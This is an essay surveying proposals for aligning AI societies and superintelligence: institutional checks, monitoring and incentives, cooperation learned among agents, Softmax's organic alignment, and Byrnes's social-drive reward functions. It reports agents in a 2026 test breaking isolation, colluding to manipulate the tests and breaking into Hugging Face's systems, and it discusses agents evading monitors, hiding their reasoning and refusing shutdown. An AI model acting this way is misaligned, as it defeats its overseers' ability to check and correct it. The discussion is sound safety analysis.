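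Expansion would be the most important thing to watch for. Hutter contrasts a world that makes ever better use of a fixed amount of matter, which might leave people alone, with one that keeps turning more matter into computers. The expanding world would compete with people for resources, and he thinks they could probably only flee, and not for long. As with the paperclip maximiser, this could happen without any dislike of people, because wanting a little more computing power would be enough.

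### Roles, checks and institutions

If a society's conduct depends on its rules, giving each mind good values may not be enough. Developers now train models largely by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", in which AIs could have defined roles like those in a court. The judge, attorneys and jury each have a set job, and the court can function whoever fills those roles. Similarly, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for unfair effects, and a court's AI might check whether the government's risk assessments met constitutional standards.

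*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) contrasts a city that relies only on police with one that also has property boundaries, contracts and traffic rules. The second city still needs some police, but most people there behave well because it is easier than behaving badly. AI agents may need such structures even when some of them are well-meaning. In a simulated conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, some agents reported others for cheating but could not punish them.

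Tomašev and colleagues give the most detailed plan. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner and a registered role that limited its tools and data, so an agent registered to read documents couldn't also make payments. Before a risky job it might have to deposit money, which it would lose if an overseer found it had been malicious or negligent. Automatic brakes would slow the market if activity suddenly surged. Monitors would look for groups of agents that were becoming too capable, and governments would set standards and decide who was liable for harm. The plan still requires developers to align each agent individually.

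Pierucci and Galisai's team puts more weight on incentives. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a "governance graph" that sets out who can act, what others can observe and what a violation costs, so that following the rules becomes each agent's best choice. Suppose an agent could gain 10 by secretly fixing prices with a rival, monitors catch half of all such schemes, and the fine is 30. The expected gain is

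10 − 0.5 × 30 = −5

so an agent that cares only about money will leave prices alone. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), found that enforced rules reduced collusion in simulated markets more than a ban in the agents' instructions did.

Incentives can work on an agent with no moral dispositions, which is a great advantage if nobody knows how to instil them. But such an agent behaves only as well as enforcement requires. If price-fixing brought in 10, the penalty were 30 and monitors caught only one scheme in five, the expected gain would be 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4, and the agent would start fixing prices. Monitors would have to improve as agents got better at hiding what they do, unless the agents had learned cooperative habits from dealing with one another.

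Institutions that work for people may also fail for AIs. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that human institutions often rely on lasting identities and reputations. A person who cheats is left with a bad reputation, but the owner of an agent caught cheating can replace it with a fresh copy. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that run agents responsible for them.

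Copies also make poor checks on one another. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 0.1 chance of missing a dangerous plan. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the reviewers are copies with exactly the same blind spot, the chance is still 0.1. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers run by different operators and, where possible, based on different model families. He offers his principles as hypotheses and wants researchers to test them by putting matched populations of agents under different rules.

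### Ends that no member holds

The main objection to relying on a society of agents is that it can pursue goals that none of its members hold. Tomašev and colleagues accept that groups can have motives distinct from their members', an idea they take from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. In a hypothetical case, three agents agree to carry out a plan only if it is legal, safe and useful, and they settle each question by majority vote. If each agent thinks the plan fails a different condition, each condition still passes by two votes to one, and the group carries out a plan that every member opposes.

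| | Legal? | Safe? | Useful? | Should the plan go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every agent has found a reason to stop, yet the group goes ahead. No agent lied or wanted a bad result, so making the agents kinder wouldn't solve the problem, but having them vote directly on the plan would. The example supports studying institutions and shows how one that looks sensible can go wrong.

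Törnberg describes a group of about 1,200 agents that went well beyond its instructions in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and got results that isolated agents probably couldn't have. They also organised efforts to manipulate the tests, and about 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked.

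Törnberg says that coordination gave rise to shared objectives beyond the agents' tasks. But each agent may already have been inclined to get a high score by any available means, and working together may only have given them more means. Either way, the agents created something like an institution, with a division of labour and norms, and it made them more dangerous. Törnberg therefore distinguishes what a collective can do from whether it serves human purposes, and warns that making it more capable won't automatically make it serve those purposes better.

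### Where people would fit

A society of agents could also sideline people without breaking any rules. Tomašev and colleagues consider a network that sets the objectives and gives people narrow jobs, such as physical work. People would still be part of the system, but they would have about as little say in what it does as a delivery driver has in how an online shop is run.

People could also come to depend on such a society. Agüera y Arcas notes that the Pirahã of the Amazon can walk into the jungle with no tools and come back three days later with food, whereas New Yorkers are so specialised that they can't survive alone. A weapon that destroyed a modern country's electronics would quickly cause mass death. If everyone relied on AI agents to keep farms and hospitals running, the agents could do comparable harm just by stopping work.

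Evans and colleagues answer that people will remain inside the institutions. They imagine people moving between mixed groups many times a day, sometimes directing many agents and sometimes sharing one with others. Citing the founders of the United States, they say no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. AIs in government and business would check each other, alongside people. Törnberg adds that people must keep legitimate authority over a collective's purposes and which risks are acceptable, though agents could decide how to do the work.

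Tomašev and colleagues think a society of agents may be easier to govern than a single mind, because overseers can regulate messages and payments more easily than hidden thoughts. That advantage lasts only as long as people can keep up, and the team admits that a capable collective might overwhelm them. If agents requested a million approvals a day and one person could properly consider 200, the job would take 5,000 people, so AI overseers would probably have to do most of it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that powerful people, or the collective itself, could take control of the oversight system and use it as a weapon.

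"Humans remain in the loop" is therefore more convincing as a proposal than as a forecast. It also assumes that power stays divided, which competition between agents may not allow. Even lasting checks and balances mainly protect those who already have some power. The American founders divided power between branches of government and between states, while hundreds of thousands of enslaved people had no share in it. People living among much more capable agents would need either some power that the agents couldn't easily take away or agents that cared about them even if they had none.

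## The view that cooperation must be learned among others

On one view, living among others is the best candidate for what could make agents care about people who have no power over them. A mind learns to cooperate by dealing with agents that it needs and that respond to what it does. A mind trained alone on a fixed set of problems won't learn this, however clever it becomes. The view is about how a mind forms, not how many minds there are.

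People are the main evidence for this view, so it depends heavily on how humans became moral.

### Partners who needed each other

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) begins its account with hunting parties in which everyone gained by working together. Theories about the evolution of cooperation usually begin instead with altruism and try to explain why anyone would help a stranger when doing so leaves the helper worse off.

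Their model is a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag together. Suppose a hare is worth 1, a share of the stag is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If p is the chance that the other hunter comes along, going for the stag is the better bet when

3p > 1

so a hunter has to be more than one-third sure of the other. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by leaving. If both chase hares, neither gains by going for the stag alone. Each pattern is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by departing from it alone, though one is three times as good as the other.

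On this account, early humans came to depend on joint hunting and gathering to survive. Each of them then had an evolutionary interest in keeping partners alive, and helping a partner paid whenever

s × B > C

Here B is the benefit of the help, C is its cost to the helper, and s is the helper's stake in that partner. Help with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 10 is worth giving if the stake is 0.3, but not if it is 0.1. The partner doesn't have to return the favour, only turn up for the next hunt.

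Partners also chose each other. *The moral psychology of obligation* (Tomasello, 2020) describes a setting where exclusion from joint work meant death, so people had good reason to worry about what their partners thought of them. They also protested when a partner treated them badly, which gave the offender a chance to do better. Tomasello thinks the sense of obligation grew out of this, as partners began to see themselves as a "we" that could make demands on each of them. Later, when groups competed with each other, these attitudes spread from hunting partners to everyone who shared a culture.

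Much of the evidence comes from comparing children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, two chimpanzees could get food only by pulling a rope at the same time. They often succeeded when the food was in two piles, but when it was in one pile in the middle, the dominant chimpanzee often took everything and the pair stopped cooperating. Three-year-old children cooperated readily in both cases. Children also shared rewards more equally after working together than after working side by side, while chimpanzees shared no differently. When an adult stops halfway through a joint task, 18-month-old infants try to get the adult to rejoin, but chimpanzees raised by humans don't.

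Those human-raised chimpanzees make this account harder to apply to AI, because growing up among cooperative creatures wasn't enough to make them cooperate as humans do. Interdependence shaped the human species over roughly two million years, and children now show the results long before they need to hunt. In *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017) admit that the original hypothesis did not readily explain why cooperation starts so early. They combine it with a rival account, on which human mothers shared childcare and babies had to win the attention of several adults. On either account, living among others seems to teach cooperation mainly to minds that are already prepared to learn it, which suggests that an AI might also need built-in social drives. Training is the closest thing an AI has to those two million years, so introducing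 a model to other agents only after training would probably be too late.

### Training in a world that does not respond

Developers mostly train AI in another way. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call the usual approach "solipsistic", after the idea that only one's own mind exists. They think it relies on three assumptions:

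- the environment doesn't depend on what the AI does;
- the world in which people use the AI will resemble its training data;
- other agents are part of the scenery, to predict and exploit, and not players who will respond.

Developers train a language model on a fixed body of text and then against a fixed model of what people like. They judge the result with fixed tests, which don't adapt when an AI gets better at them.

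In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. It doesn't depend on the agent's policy π, which is its overall way of choosing actions. Once other agents can observe the policy and adapt to it, the probabilities change:

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

The laws of physics are the same as before, but an action has different results because others now behave differently. Trivedi and colleagues define the "train-test-deploy gap" as the difference between a policy's expected reward on historical data and its expected reward once others have responded:

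Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

Suppose 100 cars travel to the same town every morning. Road A takes 10 + n/5 minutes when n cars use it, and road B always takes 25 minutes. Fifty drivers have always used A out of habit, so it has always taken 20 minutes. A navigation system trained on this record learns that A is five minutes faster and starts directing drivers from B to A.

| Drivers who switch to A | Time on A (minutes) | Saving each expects | Saving each gets |
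|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| 25 | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 5 | −5 |

If everyone takes the advice, they all spend 30 minutes on A while B is empty. The balance is at 75 cars, when both roads take 25 minutes. Retraining wouldn't necessarily lead to this balance. A system that learned only from the latest morning would send everyone to B, then send them all back to A because it had been empty.

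Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of optimisation self-undermining: the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past data, the faster others adapt and destroy the pattern. Formally, a change that improves the policy on historical data makes it worse in use:

∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0

On the road, the total time saved by the drivers who switch peaks surprisingly early, when only 12 or 13 of them do. It falls with each further driver, even though, according to the record, everyone would still save five minutes by switching.

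The result holds only if the others' adaptations harm the system enough to outweigh the direct gain. This is common where agents compete for something scarce, such as road space or restaurant tables. In other cases the adaptations help, as when a phone charger becomes more useful because other manufacturers adopt the same plug. Trivedi and colleagues also expect the usual methods to keep working well in narrow fields.

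### Predicting others and joining them

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a cleverer system could, in general, solve this problem by predicting how others respond. It would work in the road example, where a system that knew the formula would send exactly 75 cars to A. But nobody has data on how the world reacts to a machine that has never existed, and people who hear a forecast may change their behaviour because of it. A system also can't model everyone in full detail, and if it simplifies by treating the others as fixed, it repeats the original mistake. Even two rival navigation systems with 50 drivers each would struggle, because the best advice from either depends on what the other advises.

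These limits are real, but they apply to people too. Trivedi and colleagues use financial markets as an example. Nobody can reliably forecast prices far ahead, yet better forecasters can still make money from worse ones. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict other agents imperfectly but still far better than anyone else.

The more serious problem is that a correct prediction can keep everyone in a bad equilibrium. Suppose a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. A machine that has learned from years of hare hunting puts the chance that its partner will join a stag hunt at 0.1. Hunting stag then has an expected value of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the machine hunts hare. Its partner sees this and does the same. The machine's forecast was right, and both hunters get a third of what they could have had. To do better, they would have to talk and make a commitment that each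 could trust.

The road example is similar. At the balance of 75 cars on road A, every trip takes 25 minutes, as it would if nobody had built the road. Under the old habit the average was 22.5 minutes, and with 38 cars on A it would be about 22.2. So a perfect forecaster serving each driver separately would lengthen the average trip. Keeping A to 38 cars requires a toll or a rota that drivers will accept. This is close to what Trivedi and colleagues mean by cooperation, which they define as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They conclude that an AI has to take part in this process, because it can't work out the answer alone and impose it.

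They also argue that an imposed answer would lack legitimacy even if it were correct, because people in an open society must be able to challenge decisions that affect them. People resist, evade or leave arrangements they consider illegitimate. This is a good reason to want an AI that takes part in reaching decisions with others. But the need for legitimacy constrains the AI only while people can resist or leave, and a powerful superintelligence could impose its answer and ignore the complaints.

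Language models aren't quite as solipsistic as the paper's title suggests. They learn from the writing of people who bargained, quarrelled and apologised, which contains a great deal about how to get on with others. Trivedi and colleagues reply that training a model to be agreeable to a fixed set of judges doesn't prepare it for people who look for ways to exploit it. They cite experiments in which language models retaliated unforgivingly in repeated games and failed to coordinate when a game required it. Those experiments appeared in 2025 and used models well behind today's. Trivedi and colleagues predict that greater capability alone won't fix the problem, and repeating the experiments with current models would be a fair test of that prediction.

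### A measure that already includes cooperation

Genewein and colleagues reply to this argument. Their formal measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, includes tasks in which the environment keeps changing and tasks that require cooperation, so in principle an agent that maximised the score wouldn't be solipsistic. They concede in a footnote that, in practice, building a highly cooperative superintelligence would probably take carefully designed training and testing, beyond today's mostly static tests. The two papers' positions are closer than they first seem, and Joel Leibo is an author of both.

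The reply is right about an ideal agent with the highest possible score. It is much less reassuring about an agent whose score is merely very high, because the measure gives complicated tasks so little weight. Suppose the shortest program that produces a realistic society is 100 bits longer than the one that produces a simple puzzle. The society then counts for

2^(−100) ≈ 8 × 10^(−31)

times as much as the puzzle. An agent could be hopeless with people and lose almost nothing. Simple games such as the stag hunt would count for more, but they leave out most of what makes real societies difficult.

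The ideal agent, known as AIXI, also can't consider a world that contains another agent like it, because it considers only computable worlds and isn't computable itself. Genewein and colleagues point to a 2025 extension of the theory that allows for such agents, so the problem seems to be a gap in the original theory rather than a limit on all intelligent minds.

### Skill without care

An agent could be excellent at cooperative tasks and still not care about anyone. Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, and each takes account of where the others are, but Tomasello describes them as using one another as "social tools". In the laboratory, a chimpanzee will open a door for a partner when it can't get the food alone, but usually leaves the door shut when it can. An AI like this would cooperate well until it no longer needed others, which is what people most have to worry about with a superintelligence.

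Human care has equally selfish evolutionary origins, but it can be genuine. Infants as young as 14 months help adults pick up things they can't reach, and they do so without estimating how useful the adult might be as a future partner. Evolution might have produced real concern because calculated helping worked less well. Working out whom it would benefit them to help took people time, and those who hunted together every day were hard to fool. Tomasello and colleagues say that being a good collaborator is "impossible to fake" when actual partners are watching.

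A superintelligence could calculate quickly and fake concern well, so the pressures that made people kind might instead make it a careful strategist. Real concern might still develop if training began while the system was too simple to strategise, but that concern would then have to last through everything the system learned afterwards.

Cooperation, as Trivedi and colleagues use the term, doesn't require agents to care about each other. It can even include competition between individuals if that leads to good results, so a market of entirely selfish agents could qualify. Even if their argument is right, it is only about whether an AI would fit into a society without damaging it, and leaves open whether the AI would care what happened to the people there.

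### Organic alignment

The research company Softmax wants to develop real care in AI by training it alongside others. Its founder Emmett Shear, who founded the video-streaming site Twitch and was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, thinks trying to control AI is fatally flawed. According to a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025), he wants AI systems that care about people as people naturally care about each other, and that can refuse harmful requests.

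Softmax's *Align to flourish* calls the idea "organic alignment". It happens when individuals who depend on each other come to share a further goal, the flourishing of the group. Liver cells and muscle cells, for example, do very different work, but both serve the organism. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical alignment", in which an AI follows rules or obeys a person. That works until the rules or the person are wrong, and a cleverer AI is more likely to face situations where they are. Hierarchical alignment would therefore become less reliable as AIs became more capable and people needed it more.

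Softmax plans to train many agents together by reinforcement learning in simple game worlds. Each agent has to find a useful role while the others are looking for theirs, so what worked before may stop working. Softmax argues that agents therefore have to learn how to learn. If a small group learned to work together well, it would act as one larger agent. These larger agents would then train with each other, forming still larger ones, until they could form a whole with people.

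Softmax gave each team in Cogs vs Clips, one of its games, a collective score to make cooperation essential. According to PyPI's *cogames*, the game's software has since been retired in favour of a system called Coworld. Softmax's *Train, eval, test, repeat* now describes live leagues in which people and their coding agents build players that compete and cooperate.

These games can show whether agents get better at dealing with others, including ones they haven't met. But the games are poor evidence that agents care about each other, because a team score rewards a calculating team-mate as much as a devoted one. A better experiment would change the rules so that a team-mate was no longer useful, then check whether the agent still helped. *Align to flourish* presents the simulations as a way to find out whether small groups can become aligned, but doesn't report that any have. Its case for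 scaling the method up to people is mainly an analogy with biology.

The analogy has a large gap, because people and AIs lack the genetic tie that cells in a body have. Those cells descend from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes, so a liver cell that serves the body also serves copies of its own genes. Softmax writes that an organism has goals that aren't a simple sum of its parts' goals. That might be good for the organism, but bodies routinely kill cells they no longer need, and a cell's death can benefit the whole, so people have reason to be wary of becoming parts of a larger organism.

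### Loyal groups and strong defectors

A group can flourish at other people's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high without communicating. This is successful cooperation among sellers, but it harms their customers. Human groups have also united behind tyrants and carried out massacres, often with great loyalty to one another.

In Tomasello's account, the sense of obligation first covers partners and later fellow members of a group. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera write that early modern humans saw members of other groups as competitors or free riders who deserved no share of what the group produced. AIs that trained mainly with other AIs might see people the same way. Including people in the training could help, but early humans valued their partners because they needed them, and a superintelligence might not need people for long.

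Even a group with good aims could fail because of one member. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.001 chance of turning against the others. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent does so is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

Bodies have the same problem, since a single cell that stops cooperating can grow into a cancer. They usually cope because the immune system is much stronger than one bad cell. A group of AIs could cope too if its members were about equally powerful and defence was easier than attack. But if one agent could build a devastating weapon, or copy itself faster than the others could react, 999 loyal members might not be enough to stop it. Exclusion wouldn't deter it, because it could manage without the group.

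Hierarchical alignment at least lets people correct an AI whose training has gone wrong. An AI that can refuse a harmful request can also refuse to let anyone switch it off, and if its training has failed, it may be wrong about which requests are harmful. Softmax is right that the people giving the orders can also be wrong. Developers could train an AI among others and still keep the power to stop it, at least until they can tell whether it cares about its partners or only finds them useful.

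## The view that a mind must be made like a human one to share human values

Chimpanzees that grow up with people still don't cooperate as children do, so children's cooperation must depend partly on something innate. This is most likely a set of social drives, which are innate sources of reward such as pleasure at a friend's happiness or at winning someone's approval. If human kindness and honesty develop from these drives, an AI will have such dispositions only if it has the same drives, or something that serves the same function.

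Social drives can lead to real concern for others. In the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), the psychologist Dan Batson defends the hypothesis that sympathy for someone in need leads people to want that person's welfare for its own sake. He illustrates the older view, that even the purest love is a kind of bargain, with La Rochefoucauld.

People are the best example we have of minds that are very capable and often kind, which makes them a sensible model for AI. But one example can't show that a mind must be made like a human one to care about people.

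### Mammalian values

*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) is an early proposal of this kind. Sarma and Hay divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of culture. For the shared values, they rely on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven, who describe seven emotional systems in mammalian brains: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. These systems lie mostly below the cortex. Mammals differ much more in the cortex, so Sarma and Hay suggest thinking of AI as a new kind of cortex on top of the old emotional systems.

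They warn against "anthropomorphic bias", the assumption that any AI will behave like a person. But they think safety may require anthropomorphic design, which means building a particular AI to resemble a person in important ways. In their example, a household robot cooks the family cat because cats are nutritious. A robot that started out with some idea of attachment would need far fewer examples to learn why that was wrong.

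The proposal is less clear about whether the robot itself would feel any attachment. Sarma and Hay mostly treat mammalian values as a good first guess for a machine that then learns what people want by watching them. A better guess would help the machine understand people but would not make it care about them. Engineers would have to build that care into what the machine itself finds rewarding.

They would also have to choose carefully among the seven systems. Rage is one of them, and mammals care mainly for their own young. A mother bear has all seven systems and can still be dangerous to hikers.

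### Three ways to copy a person

Engineers could copy different aspects of humans by emulating a human brain, writing social drives into a learning agent's code, or training a model on what people have written.

| Method | What it copies | What it leaves out | Human faults that may come along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulating a brain | One person's drives, memories and habits | The body, and perhaps the company of people living at the same speed | All of that person's |
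| Coding social drives | The rewards behind sympathy and the wish for approval | Most other drives, and a human childhood | Flattery, favouritism, status-seeking |
| Training on human writing | What people say, and much of how they reason | The drives that moved people to write it | Common errors and prejudices, and a talent for playing villains |

Emulation copies the most of the brain and requires the least understanding of it, because nobody has to know which parts produce kindness. But the copy has to be accurate. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes a simulation, which only matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal dynamics that produce them. A simulation that matched a kind person's behaviour in every test might still act differently in a situation nobody had tested.

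In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a software copy of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections, controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed its antennae. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the fly can't form memories, because its connections don't change with experience. A human emulation with the same defect couldn't remember a promise or learn from having hurt someone. A researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain, and wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of whole animals behaving.

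*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats scanning a brain and getting the scan to work as largely separate problems. Scanning is getting cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections at about $16,000 in 1986 and expects it to approach $1 by 2030. At that price a map of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost

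86 billion × $1 = $86 billion

which is a lot, but less than some companies spend on computing. The Allen Institute still expects human emulation to take a few decades. A Stanford project has a nearer goal, a "digital twin" of the human brain that learns from five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Even if it succeeds, a model that learns to match brain data may be a simulation in the report's sense.

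Superintelligence may well arrive before emulation, which would leave the other two methods. Training on human writing is the one developers already use, but some researchers doubt that it can lead to superintelligence.

### Two explanations for impressive achievements

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a superintelligence to lie, cheat and steal whenever it gains by doing so, with no concern for who lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. He agrees that this prediction is very specific and needs a positive argument.

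Byrnes starts from what a superintelligence could do, such as build a company from nothing and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. An AI that acted at random would essentially never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

One is that the AI is a consequentialist agent, which searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms are designed to do this by any means available, and Byrnes says that anyone who worked with them in the 2010s will remember how ruthless they were. They turn harmless-sounding aims into alarming ones. Given the aim "it's good if the human is happy", they search for whatever makes happiness most certain, which could include drugging the human by force, and they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

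The other explanation is imitation, since an AI can learn to predict what a skilled person would do and then do it. Most people aren't ruthless, so an AI that copies them isn't either. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their ability this way, and he doesn't expect them to be ruthless by default.

But Byrnes denies that imitation can lead to superintelligence. Humans have the same brain design as they had in prehistoric Africa, and since then they have invented language, science and industry without training data to imitate, by pursuing goals and learning from the results. He expects that language models will keep relying on imitation and never go far beyond what people already know, so some other kind of AI will become superintelligent first. The alternative is that someone will modify language models to go further by giving them the full power of consequentialism. He thinks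 it hardly matters which happens, because both routes end with an agent that is ruthless by default.

### The sealed box

In the comments, Byrnes gives a test for the kind of ability he means. Someone puts millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world and opens it after the equivalent of thousands of years. The models pass if they have made scientific and technological progress comparable to humanity's between 30,000 BC and today.

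The models would need somewhere to keep their discoveries. Byrnes doubts that notes would be enough, because models struggle with a large body of connected ideas that weren't in their training. He compares this to inventing linear algebra with a series of clever people who each get one hour and can leave notes for the next. Nobody would have time to learn the earlier ideas well enough to add to them. So the models' weights would have to keep changing, and something would have to decide which new ideas they learned from.

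An invented calculation shows why that decision matters. Suppose each idea builds on the one before and is sound with probability 0.99. The chance that a chain of 500 contains no mistakes is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

So something has to catch the errors. Byrnes thinks that whatever does this amounts to an objective, and that the longer the box stays shut, the more of each model's knowledge will come from pursuing that objective. The decency the models learned from human writing would be diluted until none was left.

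The argument that a mind needs some check is convincing, but not every check makes a mind ruthless. A proof checker rejects false theorems, and a model can't satisfy it by deceiving a customer. Judging a model by its profits is much more dangerous because deceiving customers can raise them. Byrnes's argument is therefore stronger for an AI that runs companies than for one that proves theorems, and people will want both kinds of AI.

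His claim that only two explanations work is also weaker than it sounds. When a commenter questioned it, he answered that he would probably have heard of a third if there were one. Another commenter pointed out that people learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor an especially dangerous way to pursue a goal. The AI discoveries of 2026 are some evidence against his low estimate of what language models can do.

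### The optimists' reply

Many optimists accept that a superintelligence would have to pursue goals, but think it could do so as a decent person does. A model that starts by imitating people might acquire human-like aims and keep them when developers later train it by reward. It would then pursue its goals within moral limits, like a scientist who badly wants a result but won't fake the data.

One commenter thought this more likely than not, but was less confident about a superintelligence. The plan relies on character training, which teaches a model to have a particular personality. Developers would continue this training after the first round. If it made up a tenth of what the model learned in the box, it would remain a tenth however long the box was shut. The model could also check its new habits against its existing values, as people do when they notice that meeting a target at work no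 longer serves the reason they cared about it.

Byrnes objects that models are good at imitating what people know but bad at imitating how they learn. A model can write like a student who hasn't yet studied a branch of mathematics, or like the same student a month later. After reading the diaries of a thousand such students, it would know the subject and their usual misconceptions, but it wouldn't have learned how to invent a subject that nobody has studied. If he is right, developers will have to give models that ability some other way, and that method may not also give the models scruples.

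The optimists also appeal to evolution, which mostly met people's need to seem like good partners by making them good partners. Developers can watch an AI more closely than people watch each other, look inside it and rerun its choices, so similar pressure might work at least as well on AI. Byrnes answers that evolution shaped the human reward function itself, whereas developers usually write an AI's reward function by hand and then train the AI to maximise it. Under a fixed reward function, a scheming AI can copy any honest behaviour that is rewarded and drop it when the reward stops. If developers find the scheming and train against whatever revealed it, they may only teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

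Looking inside would still help, because developers who learned that one reward function produces schemers could try another, provided they had a better one.

### What forced bliss has to do with sympathy

Byrnes has spent years looking for a better reward function in the human brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and an older part that steers the learning with innate drives. These drives include hunger, pain and, he thinks, the sources of compassion and spite. He proposes that a single circuit produces one of four social rewards, depending on whether a person sees someone as a friend or an enemy and whether that someone is thinking about them.

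| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: their pleasure feels good | Approval: their good opinion feels good |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good | Provocation: picking a fight feels good |

As far as he knows, no one has yet found the neurons that would tell friend from enemy, so this is a hypothesis about brains. It could still be useful for AI, because a reward can work in a machine even if evolution never used it.

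*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026) considers what would happen if programmers used the top row and left out the bottom one. Byrnes imagines that someone has built an AI that learns as the brain does, found it ruthless, and asked him what reward function to write.

Sympathy alone would be a bad basis for an AI's values. Suppose the AI's reward is the total pleasure it believes people feel, and that an ordinary life scores 6 while a life strapped to a table on a heroin drip scores 10. Most people would refuse the drip, but their refusal matters to the AI only if it lowers their pleasure, and the drug prevents that. The AI therefore gains 4 for each person it straps down. It understands what people want and acts from one of the kindest human motives, but it has no other values to restrain it.

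People feel a weaker form of the same temptation. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes mentions the temptation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, if that would work, and the history of lobotomies. He thinks the wish for approval usually keeps people from acting this way, because most would be ashamed to treat a friend like that.

To see how approval might restrain the AI, suppose it also loses 8 whenever it does something it would be ashamed of. Strapping someone down now scores

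10 − 8 = 2

which is less than 6, so it leaves people alone. But if it later invents a drug that scores 100, the total is 92 and the straps come out again. A fixed amount of shame therefore stops working once technology makes enough pleasure available. Either the shame has to rule out certain acts altogether, or the reward for pleasure has to level off. Byrnes argues that between a sympathy drive too weak to matter and one that crushes everything else there should be a range that works. He admits that nobody knows where it is, and the range might move as the AI's powers grow.

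### From approval to pride

A drive for approval could go wrong just as badly. An AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

Byrnes thinks the desire for approval can develop into something safer. Besides wanting praise from those around them, people imagine how they would look to someone they admire, and after a while they take pride in being a certain kind of person. Some try to live up to a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed into approving of them because he doesn't exist. Byrnes himself worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about being honest as well as about what others think of him.

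This kind of pride is about the act as well as its results. An AI proud of respecting people's choices would have a reason not to strap anyone down, even if it expected everyone to thank it afterwards.

Pride can attach to almost anything, though. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology describes it as a system that evolved to make people do what others value and then advertise it. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that social approval and disapproval influence how norms spread. A child in a violent gang can learn to be proud of violence much as another child learns to be proud of telling the truth.

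Byrnes describes two ways for someone to become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might want to be one because his friends admire connoisseurs, or he might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them. For an AI, the first way is risky because being honest and seeming honest both win approval, and seeming honest is easier to learn. Byrnes prefers the second way. He would make the AI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. This AI, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people what it found, even when they didn't want to hear it.

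This is his favourite plan, and he expects it to fail. One worry is that the AI would impose bliss slowly, by nudging social norms until strapping people to tables seemed normal. An AI with foresight might notice where the nudges were leading and be ashamed of that too, but only if it cared enough about the distant result. Another worry is that pride may need occasional contact with people who can shame you, which an AI far more powerful than everyone else might not have.

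Leaving out the bottom row of the table may not remove its effects either. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, Byrnes explains how wanting approval can lead someone to punish others. If Carol admires Doris, and Doris values honesty, Carol can impress her by getting angry at a liar. She might punish the liar without feeling much anger. So an AI with no spite could still learn to be harsh to people its makers disliked.

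### Who counts

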